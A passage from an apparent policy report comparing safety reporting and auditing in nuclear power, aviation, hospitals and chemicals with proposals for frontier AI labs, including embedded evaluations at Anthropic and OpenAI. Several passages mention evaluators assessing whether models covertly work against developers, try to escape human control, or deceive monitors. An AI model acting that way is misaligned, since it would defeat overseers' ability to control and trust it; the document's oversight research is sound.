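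The evidence is only partly encouraging for AI, because competing nuclear plants sell identical electricity and one plant's safety advice doesn't help another take its customers. The plant sales therefore provide evidence on whether pressure for profit harms safety, but little on whether close rivals will share information. Wolak and Taylor compare nuclear power with finance and warn that safety regulation may need to change in the restructured electricity industry, because a company's financial interests can conflict more sharply with public safety.

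If nuclear operators replaced the two labs in the repeated game, they would have a low cost of sharing (c), a good chance of noticing a partner's failures (q), and decades of future dealings to protect. With c at 0.5, q at 0.5, and the benefit (b) still at 5, sharing can last if the weight on the next round is at least 0.18. In the earlier example, with c at 2 and q at 0.25, the weight had to be at least 0.73. The nuclear figures are also only illustrative, but they show why INPO's success doesn't imply that the same method would work among AI labs.

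Like nuclear operators, frontier labs are few enough to know one another and share a collective reputation. But nuclear technology changes slowly, so a report about a valve can remain useful for decades. A review every 17 months would miss entire generations of AI models. An AI version of INPO would have to review labs much more often and focus on lasting features, such as how they monitor tests and respond to warnings.

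The largest difference may be the regulator. A nuclear plant cannot operate without the NRC's license, while no American law in force requires a comparable license for a frontier model. The government forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls rather than an established procedure with known criteria for withdrawing or restoring a model. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start without a federal regulator to back it, so a lab could respond to its criticism much as Philadelphia Electric responded to INPO's before 1987.

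Even the NRC is now inspecting less. In 2025, it told its inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of the higher standard number. In April 2026, it approved further cuts to its baseline program, including a plan to drop five inspection procedures and move their most important parts into others, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency based the changes partly on the industry's improved record. If serious problems at plants become more common, that will suggest INPO's peer pressure depended on close government inspection as well as on the power to close a plant.

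## Aviation and hospitals: protected reports beside compulsory ones

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. The controller cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, although they were still over high ground. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

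Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently started a program that let its crews report safety problems anonymously, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). The crew reported the incident through the program, and United warned its other pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The warning never reached TWA's pilots. The FAA later said it hadn't known what to do with the information, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the pilots' association AOPA with Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's reporting system.

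Nothing suggests that United deliberately kept the warning from a competitor. It told its own pilots and its regulator, but neither United nor the regulator had an established way to tell other airlines. If an AI developer reported an incident to a state office today, its rivals would be in much the same position as those airlines.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In May 1975, the FAA announced its own reporting program and promised to waive discipline for most people who reported promptly. It received no reports in six months, Connell told AOPA. Pilots doubted that an agency with the power to suspend their licenses would ignore what they confessed, and their union said that the FAA could not be the one to receive the reports. Some pilots may also have been waiting for the new system, since the FAA had agreed in August to hand the program over to NASA.

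NASA suited the role because it knew aviation and had no power to punish anyone. It also wanted the reports for its research on human error. The FAA paid for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on April 15, 1976.

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Expert analysts read it and may phone the reporter for more detail. They then date-stamp the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, send it back and keep no copy of it. They also delete the aircraft's number and the names of people and companies. The public database lists many incidents under a placeholder airport, ZZZ. If a hazard seems urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

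William Reynard, who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, distinguished two kinds of immunity in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. "Use immunity" means the FAA can't use a report against the people in it. "Transactional immunity" shields the reporter from punishment for the event itself, even if the FAA learns about it another way. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

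The FAA narrowed the second kind of immunity, which protects pilots from penalties, in 1979. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who breaks a rule avoids a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot had no other violation in the past five years, and the pilot sent a report to NASA within ten days. The FAA can still record the violation. Neither kind of immunity covers crimes or accidents, and NASA passes on reports of these with the names attached.

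This gives pilots a selfish reason to report. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out, and a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000. Filing the form is then worth $500 to the pilot on average. Immunity can't be the only motive, though, because about 42% of reports don't involve any broken rule, according to AOPA.

Airlines must also immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, of any accident and certain serious incidents. The protection covers what a pilot tells NASA, but a report to NASA doesn't replace any legal duty to report the event itself.

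The system received about 400 reports a month early on, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). No reporter's identity has leaked. In February 2026, a slower month, 8,846 reports led to 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports.

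The totals are evidence that people trust the system, but they don't measure how dangerous flying is. *ASRS*, a paper in NASA's series on the system, cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events. NASA also calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable".

### How airlines pool their data

Many airlines also run programs in which employees report mistakes to the company, with limited immunity from the FAA. *ASRS* warns that an airline may suppress information from these programs that would embarrass it or help competitors. Even an honest airline may keep a useful lesson to itself, as United in effect did in 1974.

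In October 2007, the FAA and the industry began pooling this information through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program. ASIAS combines employees' reports and data from airlines' flight recorders with official sources, including compulsory reports. Seven airlines joined at the start, and more than 220 aircraft operators now take part.

The airlines give analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organization, access to records without names, under an agreement to use the data only to improve safety. They don't share raw data with one another. Since 2010, an airline has been able to compare its own record with an anonymous industry average. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that contributing airlines were among the first to receive the analyses and benchmarks. This arrangement rewards airlines for contributing without requiring them to judge each other's honesty.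 Outsiders can't yet confirm that the Frontier Model Forum has this kind of reciprocity.

Supporters of this approach often cite an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States. MITRE credits the fall to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry founded in 1997. GAJSC, a safety committee for private aviation, dates it to 1998–2008. The pooling program started only in 2007, so it can't have caused much of the improvement. The partnership probably helped, but aircraft, warning systems and training also improved over the decade. Some improvement was likely after a year as bad as 1996, when two crashes killed 340 people.

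A later accident showed that collecting reports isn't enough. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Airliners and helicopters had come too close to each other there more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024, and extremely close in 85 of those cases, according to *Flying*. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* explains that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but did not analyze the data sufficiently or act in time. The Army took only a limited part in safety reporting systems.

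Confidentiality can also keep information from people who need it. Todd Hauptli, who heads an association of airport executives, told a Senate hearing that airports don't get all the safety information they want, according to AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don’t Talk About*. Many airports are subject to open-records laws, so pilots and controllers fear that anything they share will become public. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* that the FAA issued an order in October 2026 protecting certain safety information that industry groups share.

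### Compulsory and protected reports in Denmark

Denmark made aviation safety reports both compulsory and protected under one system. Before that, its aviation authority collected pilots' reports without protecting them. In 1997, the freedom-of-information law forced the authority to disclose their contents. Airlines complained, and in 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*.

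Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the resulting system, in which pilots, controllers and some others must report safety problems and can be fined if they don't. If they report within 72 hours, they are immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and drug or alcohol abuse. Anyone who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offense.

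After two years, flight reports to Denmark's aviation authority had risen by more than 75%, according to its *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 870 of these concerned air traffic control, including many events of a type nobody had reported before. The increase lasted, and reports averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

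The 75% rise is less impressive if it is measured from the low point after 1997. If flight reports had fallen by half and stayed there, a 75% rise would bring them back to about 88% of their 1996 level. The air traffic reports are better evidence of a real gain because they were largely new.

Parliament also introduced immunity, confidentiality and the duty to report at the same time, so the 2001 figures don't show the separate effect of each. The earlier fall is more informative because the main change then was the loss of confidentiality. Dekker and Laursen describe similar collapses in other confidential systems when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had reported. Still, Denmark's experience shows that a legal duty to report doesn't have to make people less candid if the law also protects them.

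More reports can make an industry look worse at first. The Danish aviation authority noticed many cases of aircraft entering runways without permission and began a campaign against them in late 2002. Recorded cases among private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Some of the initial rise probably came from better reporting. If a legislature judged AI labs by their incident counts, it could easily punish the lab that reported its incidents most candidly.

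### Southwest Airlines and voluntary disclosure

The FAA also offers immunity to companies. Under its voluntary disclosure policy, the FAA waives civil penalties if an airline finds its own violation and acts promptly to disclose and fix it. The FAA does this to encourage airlines to look for problems.

In 2007, Southwest Airlines found that it had not inspected 46 of its Boeing 737s for fuselage cracks, which could cause a sudden loss of cabin pressure. FAA inspectors encouraged the airline to disclose the lapse formally but let it keep flying the aircraft. The planes made 1,451 flights over eight days, according to AviationPros' *U.S. Watchdog To Review Airline Safety Program*. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

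The case became public in 2008 after whistleblowers came forward. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated, and *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) reported that FAA inspectors had grown too close to Southwest and had repeatedly accepted its disclosures without making sure that it had solved the problems. The airline eventually paid a $7.5 million fine.

The FAA misapplied the policy. The airline kept flying uninspected aircraft, so it hadn't fixed the violation and hadn't earned immunity. But the arrangement also encouraged leniency, because the airline avoided a fine and the inspectors could count a cooperative disclosure as a success. NASA doesn't supervise the people who report to it, so it has no such relationship to protect.

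The problem later returned. The FAA found that its office overseeing Southwest had wrongly accepted several events, including two accidents in 2019, as voluntary disclosures. An AI regulator that offered similar immunity would need someone outside the supervising office to check which disclosures qualified and whether the lab had fixed what it reported.

### Legal privilege for hospitals

Hospitals set out to copy aviation. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It recommended compulsory reports for the most serious harm and confidential, voluntary ones for lesser harm and near misses.

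Congress created the voluntary part of hospital reporting with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send accounts of errors and near misses to a patient safety organization, which collects them from many hospitals and looks for common causes. The act calls this material "patient safety work product" and makes it privileged, so a patient suing the hospital generally can't obtain it or use it in court. It is also exempt from public-records requests.

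The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or anything the hospital collects separately for another purpose. The act also leaves state reporting duties in place. About half the states require hospitals to report certain serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, though they define these events differently.

Protected and compulsory reports often describe the same event, and hospitals and patients have gone to court over which kind a document is. The best-known case is *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents", and state law requires hospitals to keep internal incident reports. The family of a woman with a severe neurological injury sued a Jacksonville hospital and requested these records. The hospital handed over the reports it had filed with the state but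 withheld others that it had placed in its system for sharing with a patient safety organization.

In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family. It reasoned that state law required the hospital to create and keep the reports, so the hospital couldn't make them privileged by also putting them in its patient safety system. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Kentucky's highest court had ruled similarly in 2014, but in 2016 it allowed a hospital to keep the privilege if it met its state reporting duties separately. In 2024, a federal appeals court went further, holding that a document could be privileged under the act even if the hospital also used it for another purpose.

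The Florida court had a good reason for its decision. If a hospital could make any record secret by sending a copy to a patient safety organization, the federal act would defeat the state's law. But a nurse filling in an incident form can't know how a court will later rule. NASA's promise is much easier to understand, and the FAA has put it into its regulations.

### How much hospital staff leave out

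The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had doctors review the medical records of Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2008. About 13.5% of patients had suffered a serious adverse event, and a similar share had suffered temporary harm. In a 2012 follow-up, the inspector general estimated that hospitals' own incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of these events.

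Fear of lawsuits explains only some of the underreporting. Hospital administrators said that staff had not recognized 62% of the events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but hadn't in that case. Even perfect confidentiality won't lead a nurse to report an event that seems to be a normal complication of treatment.

State mandates did little better. Only 12% of the events were reportable under state rules, and hospitals reported 1% of all the events to the states. In most of the missed cases, the failure came earlier, when the hospital's internal system didn't pick up the event.

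The inspector general later reviewed patients from October 2018, nearly a decade after the federal rules for patient safety organizations took effect. Hospitals still did not capture about half of the harm, again often because staff didn't consider it harm. This appears to be an improvement on the first review, though the two figures are only roughly comparable.

In a survey the inspector general published in 2019, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent future harm. The hospitals' opinions are weak evidence that care became safer. Learning at the national level was also slow, because the federal database meant to combine the organizations' data opened only in 2019, 14 years after Congress passed the act.

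Pennsylvania has had more success in collecting reports. Since 2004, its hospitals have had to report near misses as well as serious harm to an independent state agency, the Patient Safety Authority, which keeps the reports confidential and can't punish hospitals. It receives well over 200,000 reports a year, and the great majority involve no harm to the patient. As in Denmark, requiring reports and protecting them seem to work together, although the number of reports doesn't show how many events staff still miss.

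### Why aviation did better

| System | Who reports | Who receives the report | What the reporter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's system | Individuals, voluntarily | NASA, which can't punish them | Anonymity and, usually, no penalty |
| FAA voluntary disclosure | Airlines, voluntarily | The airline's regulator | No civil penalty if the airline fixes the problem |
| Denmark since 2001 | Individuals, by law | The aviation authority | Confidentiality and immunity |
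| Patient safety organizations | Hospitals, usually voluntarily | A private organization that the hospital chooses | Privilege in court |

Protected reporting probably works better in aviation than in hospitals, but by an unknown margin. People usually consider it a success in aviation because of the number of reports, and a disappointment in hospitals because of the share of events that staff missed. Nobody has a comparable share for NASA's system, and most of its reports concern events in which nobody was hurt. Chris Sununu, who heads the airlines' trade association, told the Senate that there were thousands more near misses than the public hears about.

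Some of the difference between aviation and hospitals comes from personal danger, because a pilot, unlike a surgeon, may die from their own serious mistake. But air traffic controllers don't risk their lives either, and Danish controllers reported readily once the law protected them. Personal danger may encourage reporting, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

Lawsuits are a more convincing explanation. Most aviation incidents leave nobody with a legal claim, as Reynard observed, and NASA's system excludes accidents, which do. The hospital act is meant to protect accounts of events that injured someone, and that person's lawyer has a strong reason to challenge the privilege.

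NASA's system also gives pilots a reason to report, since the stamped strip can prevent a suspension. The hospital privilege mainly protects the hospital, and a nurse who skips the form usually loses nothing. Nurses report to their employer, which decides what to pass on, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline.

Mistakes are also easier to recognize in aviation. Pilots are assigned a specific altitude, for example, and radar and flight recorders show when they have left it, so they know what counts as a deviation and that someone else may notice it. Hospitals have no equivalent for most kinds of harm, and the 62% of events that staff didn't recognize suggest that failure to recognize harm matters more than secrecy.

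### When the reporter is a company

Immunity from a regulator's penalties is worth less to a company than to a pilot. The FAA can spare pilots what they fear most, which is losing their licenses. A state could waive an AI lab's fine, but the lab may worry more about lawsuits, investigations elsewhere and losing customers, so the waiver would remove only a small part of the risk of sharing safety information.

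Removing names also works less well for AI labs than for airlines, because an unnamed airline could be any of dozens, while there are few frontier labs and rivals may recognize a model from its behavior. A neutral body could still help by combining findings from several labs before passing them on, as MITRE does for airlines. The airlines' data pool is a closer precedent than the nuclear industry's peer reviews among local monopolies, because airlines compete for customers, as labs do. But airlines fly the same few types of aircraft into the same airports, so they may have more hazards in common than labs do.

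Companies have as much trouble recognizing a problem as individuals do. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert in June 2026 and let the test continue, much as nurses didn't see harm as reportable. Labs have an advantage over hospitals because their systems record what a model does in a test. A lab can search those records for failures that nobody noticed at the time, as Anthropic did in 2026. Airlines use flight recorder data in the same way, without waiting for pilots to report their own mistakes.

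A researcher who saw a test go wrong could also report it directly to an independent body that had no power over the lab, so management could not filter the report first. California protects whistleblowers at frontier labs, but mainly for reports of serious dangers and violations of the law, while NASA accepts reports of anything that seems unsafe. But only five or six people may have worked on a particular test, so an employer could guess who wrote the report. The body could reduce this risk by warning labs about the fault, such as a test machine left connected to the internet, without describing the event that revealed it.

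## When outside audits can be trusted

When a lab tells its rivals that it tested a new model for dangerous behavior and found nothing, they can't inspect the tests and can only consider whether the lab has been honest before. An auditor who has read the lab's records can make the claim credible enough for rivals to act on, for example by keeping to an agreement to slow down. But the auditor has to be skilled enough to find what the lab missed or hid, independent enough not to need the lab's approval, and free to publish the result.

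### Promises and certificates in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1988, the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. For years, members judged their own progress, and the association didn't punish those that fell short.

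King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the promises reduced pollution. They weighted by toxicity the emissions that about 3,600 chemical facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the program, and members improved more slowly than firms outside it.

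Members differed from other firms from the start, so the program may not have caused the gap. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for that difference. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To isolate the effect of membership, they used factors that influenced whether a firm joined but should not otherwise have affected its pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

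The same two economists found a very different effect on accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also from 2013. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of almost 70%. A likely reason is that an explosion shuts down the plant where it happens, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. If AI developers behave similarly, a voluntary code will do more to stop thieves from copying their models than to limit harm to the public.

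The association made outside certification a condition of membership in 2005. The pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they cover only years when members' promises were not audited. But certification has a weakness, because the company hires the certifier, who checks whether it has the right management procedures, not how much its plants emit. Illinois's auditors will similarly check whether labs follow their own safety frameworks.

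*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some facilities had disclosed their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and, in doing so, committed to finding and fixing problems themselves. They were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record were much less likely to follow through. Self-policing therefore worked best among the companies that needed it least, those that already obeyed the law and were closely watched by regulators.

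### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution board. Under the original rules, every plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the board, that tested different rules on 473 plants. The researchers picked 233 plants at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the original ones.

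Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it didn't. In response, the plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

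The particulate figures show that passing a dishonest audit is weak evidence of compliance. If auditors never failed a plant that was within the limit, then of every 100 plants, 41 passed correctly and another 52 passed despite exceeding the limit. A pass would therefore raise the estimated chance that a plant complied from 41% to only 44%. If the reform removed 80% of the false passes and nothing else changed, about 51 plants would pass, including the 41 that complied, so a pass would mean an 80% chance of compliance. The same calculation applies when an AI lab reads a rival's clean audit.

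Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. This suggests that the arrangement caused the false reports, rather than the auditors' characters. The experiment doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced nearly all of them together. The pollution board could also act on a true reading by closing a plant, whereas an AI auditor's finding has much less force if it goes only to the company.

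### How much an AI audit can establish

Smoke is also much easier to measure than most AI risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works for METR but was giving her own views, wants outside investigators to focus on producing and publishing evidence because they don't yet have a clear standard to certify against.

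Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover a single system. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization.

AAL-1 matches the industry's best practice as of January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of company-wide risks. Nobody could yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

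A rival wants to know whether a lab discovered a flaw and kept quiet. No audit currently possible can rule that out, which seriously limits how much audits can support information sharing. An audit at a lower level can still make concealment riskier.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise a lab could keep citing a favorable result for a model it has since retrained. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI models and so stand to gain from demand for audits.

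Even auditors with good access may lack the competence to use it well. The outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Labs produce far more records than people can read, so auditors will need AI tools, which will also have to be audited.

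### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, on terms very different from Anthropic's.

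| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad assessment of risks, incidents and practices, by six staff | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six staff for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
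| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Own report, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published findings |

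METR's staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. Earlier in the negotiations, though, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

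*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. Publishing refusals gives OpenAI a reputational reason to agree to requests.

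Conversations with staff are more tightly controlled. At OpenAI, Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

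Apollo can publish what an approved employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, as thezvi recounts. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may now hesitate to be candid with an assessor. All three researchers criticized the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

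OpenAI had no legal duty to admit outside assessors. The pilots may lead to more access, and Transluce expects it to be broader in a second assessment in early 2027. But as OpenAI describes them, none of the four tasks includes checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments or warns other labs about the flaws it finds.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Both companies choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff will work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security and confidentiality are reasonable concerns, but a lab could still use such a power to keep out a persistent critic, and outsiders would have trouble proving it.

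Most of these auditors aren't paid the way Gujarat's were. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, though labs give it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of AI. Transluce is also working without pay, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, but that neither source existed yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)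 acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

An auditor that refuses payment still isn't independent if it needs the lab's permission to do its work. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while METR, in the highest tier, can publish without approval. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after its current review. An evaluator in that position could easily conclude that a mild report would improve its chances.

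METR's record suggests that harsh reports don't always end an auditor's relationship with a lab. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report didn't support the conclusion that AI research automation posed very little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet. A lab has some reason to keep an auditor that criticizes it if it wants others to believe that auditor.

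Central payment would be the easiest of Gujarat's reforms to copy. Every large lab could pay into a fund that pays the auditors. Random assignment is harder because few organizations can do the work and some labs would object to particular ones. Repeat checks may be easier than in Gujarat, since a second auditor can rerun a sample of tests on a saved copy of the same model, while a plant's emissions change from day to day. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that would set standards for auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and such a body could also run the repeat checks.

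### What rivals learn from a redacted audit

METR's most revealing audit so far began before the embedded program and was separate from it. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers. METR published its conclusions on November 5, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

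Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. An index of benchmark results that Anthropic uses gave 1.9. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, again with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers very little weight, partly because a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

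Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but sometimes couldn't describe them clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

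Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive. These reasons can both be true, but because they led to the same redactions, the public can't tell how much each mattered.

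Outsiders still learned something important from the audit that they couldn't have learned from Anthropic's own publications. METR had also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

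Rivals therefore learned roughly how fast Anthropic was moving, but not why. The speed may be the more useful of the two for an agreement to slow down. Restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model can depend on quick detection, and METR published a week after its review ended. But the estimate would have to be more precise, because a rival couldn't tell from a range of 1.3 to 3 whether Anthropic had kept a promise to limit its pace. News of Anthropic's speed could also provoke a rival to hurry, unless auditors measured every leading lab the same way.

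Redaction does more damage when labs want to learn from one another's safety work. Cotra points out that competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share details privately, so they mainly learn from what others publish. Researchers at AI companies told her that they read other labs' reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring, but the reports were often too vague to be as useful as they could be. If an auditor finds that a lab's monitoring misses a certain kind of deception, an unredacted account would let every other lab test for the same gap.

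Contracts could let a lab redact whatever would speed up a competitor's research, but not failures of its safeguards or the methods that exposed them. Some disputes would remain, because the same training data can reveal both a risk and a trade secret. In those cases, an independent reader could see everything and say whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. OpenAI has accepted a version of this for Transluce, whose complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A committee attached to the audited company won't reassure a rival much, but an auditor from another lab could do the same job under a confidentiality agreement.

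### Auditors who serve several labs

An auditor with several clients can notice that two of them have the same problem. METR tried this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one with disclosures the companies had approved. A lab could use the public report to see where its own practices fell behind, at least on the points its competitors had let METR publish.

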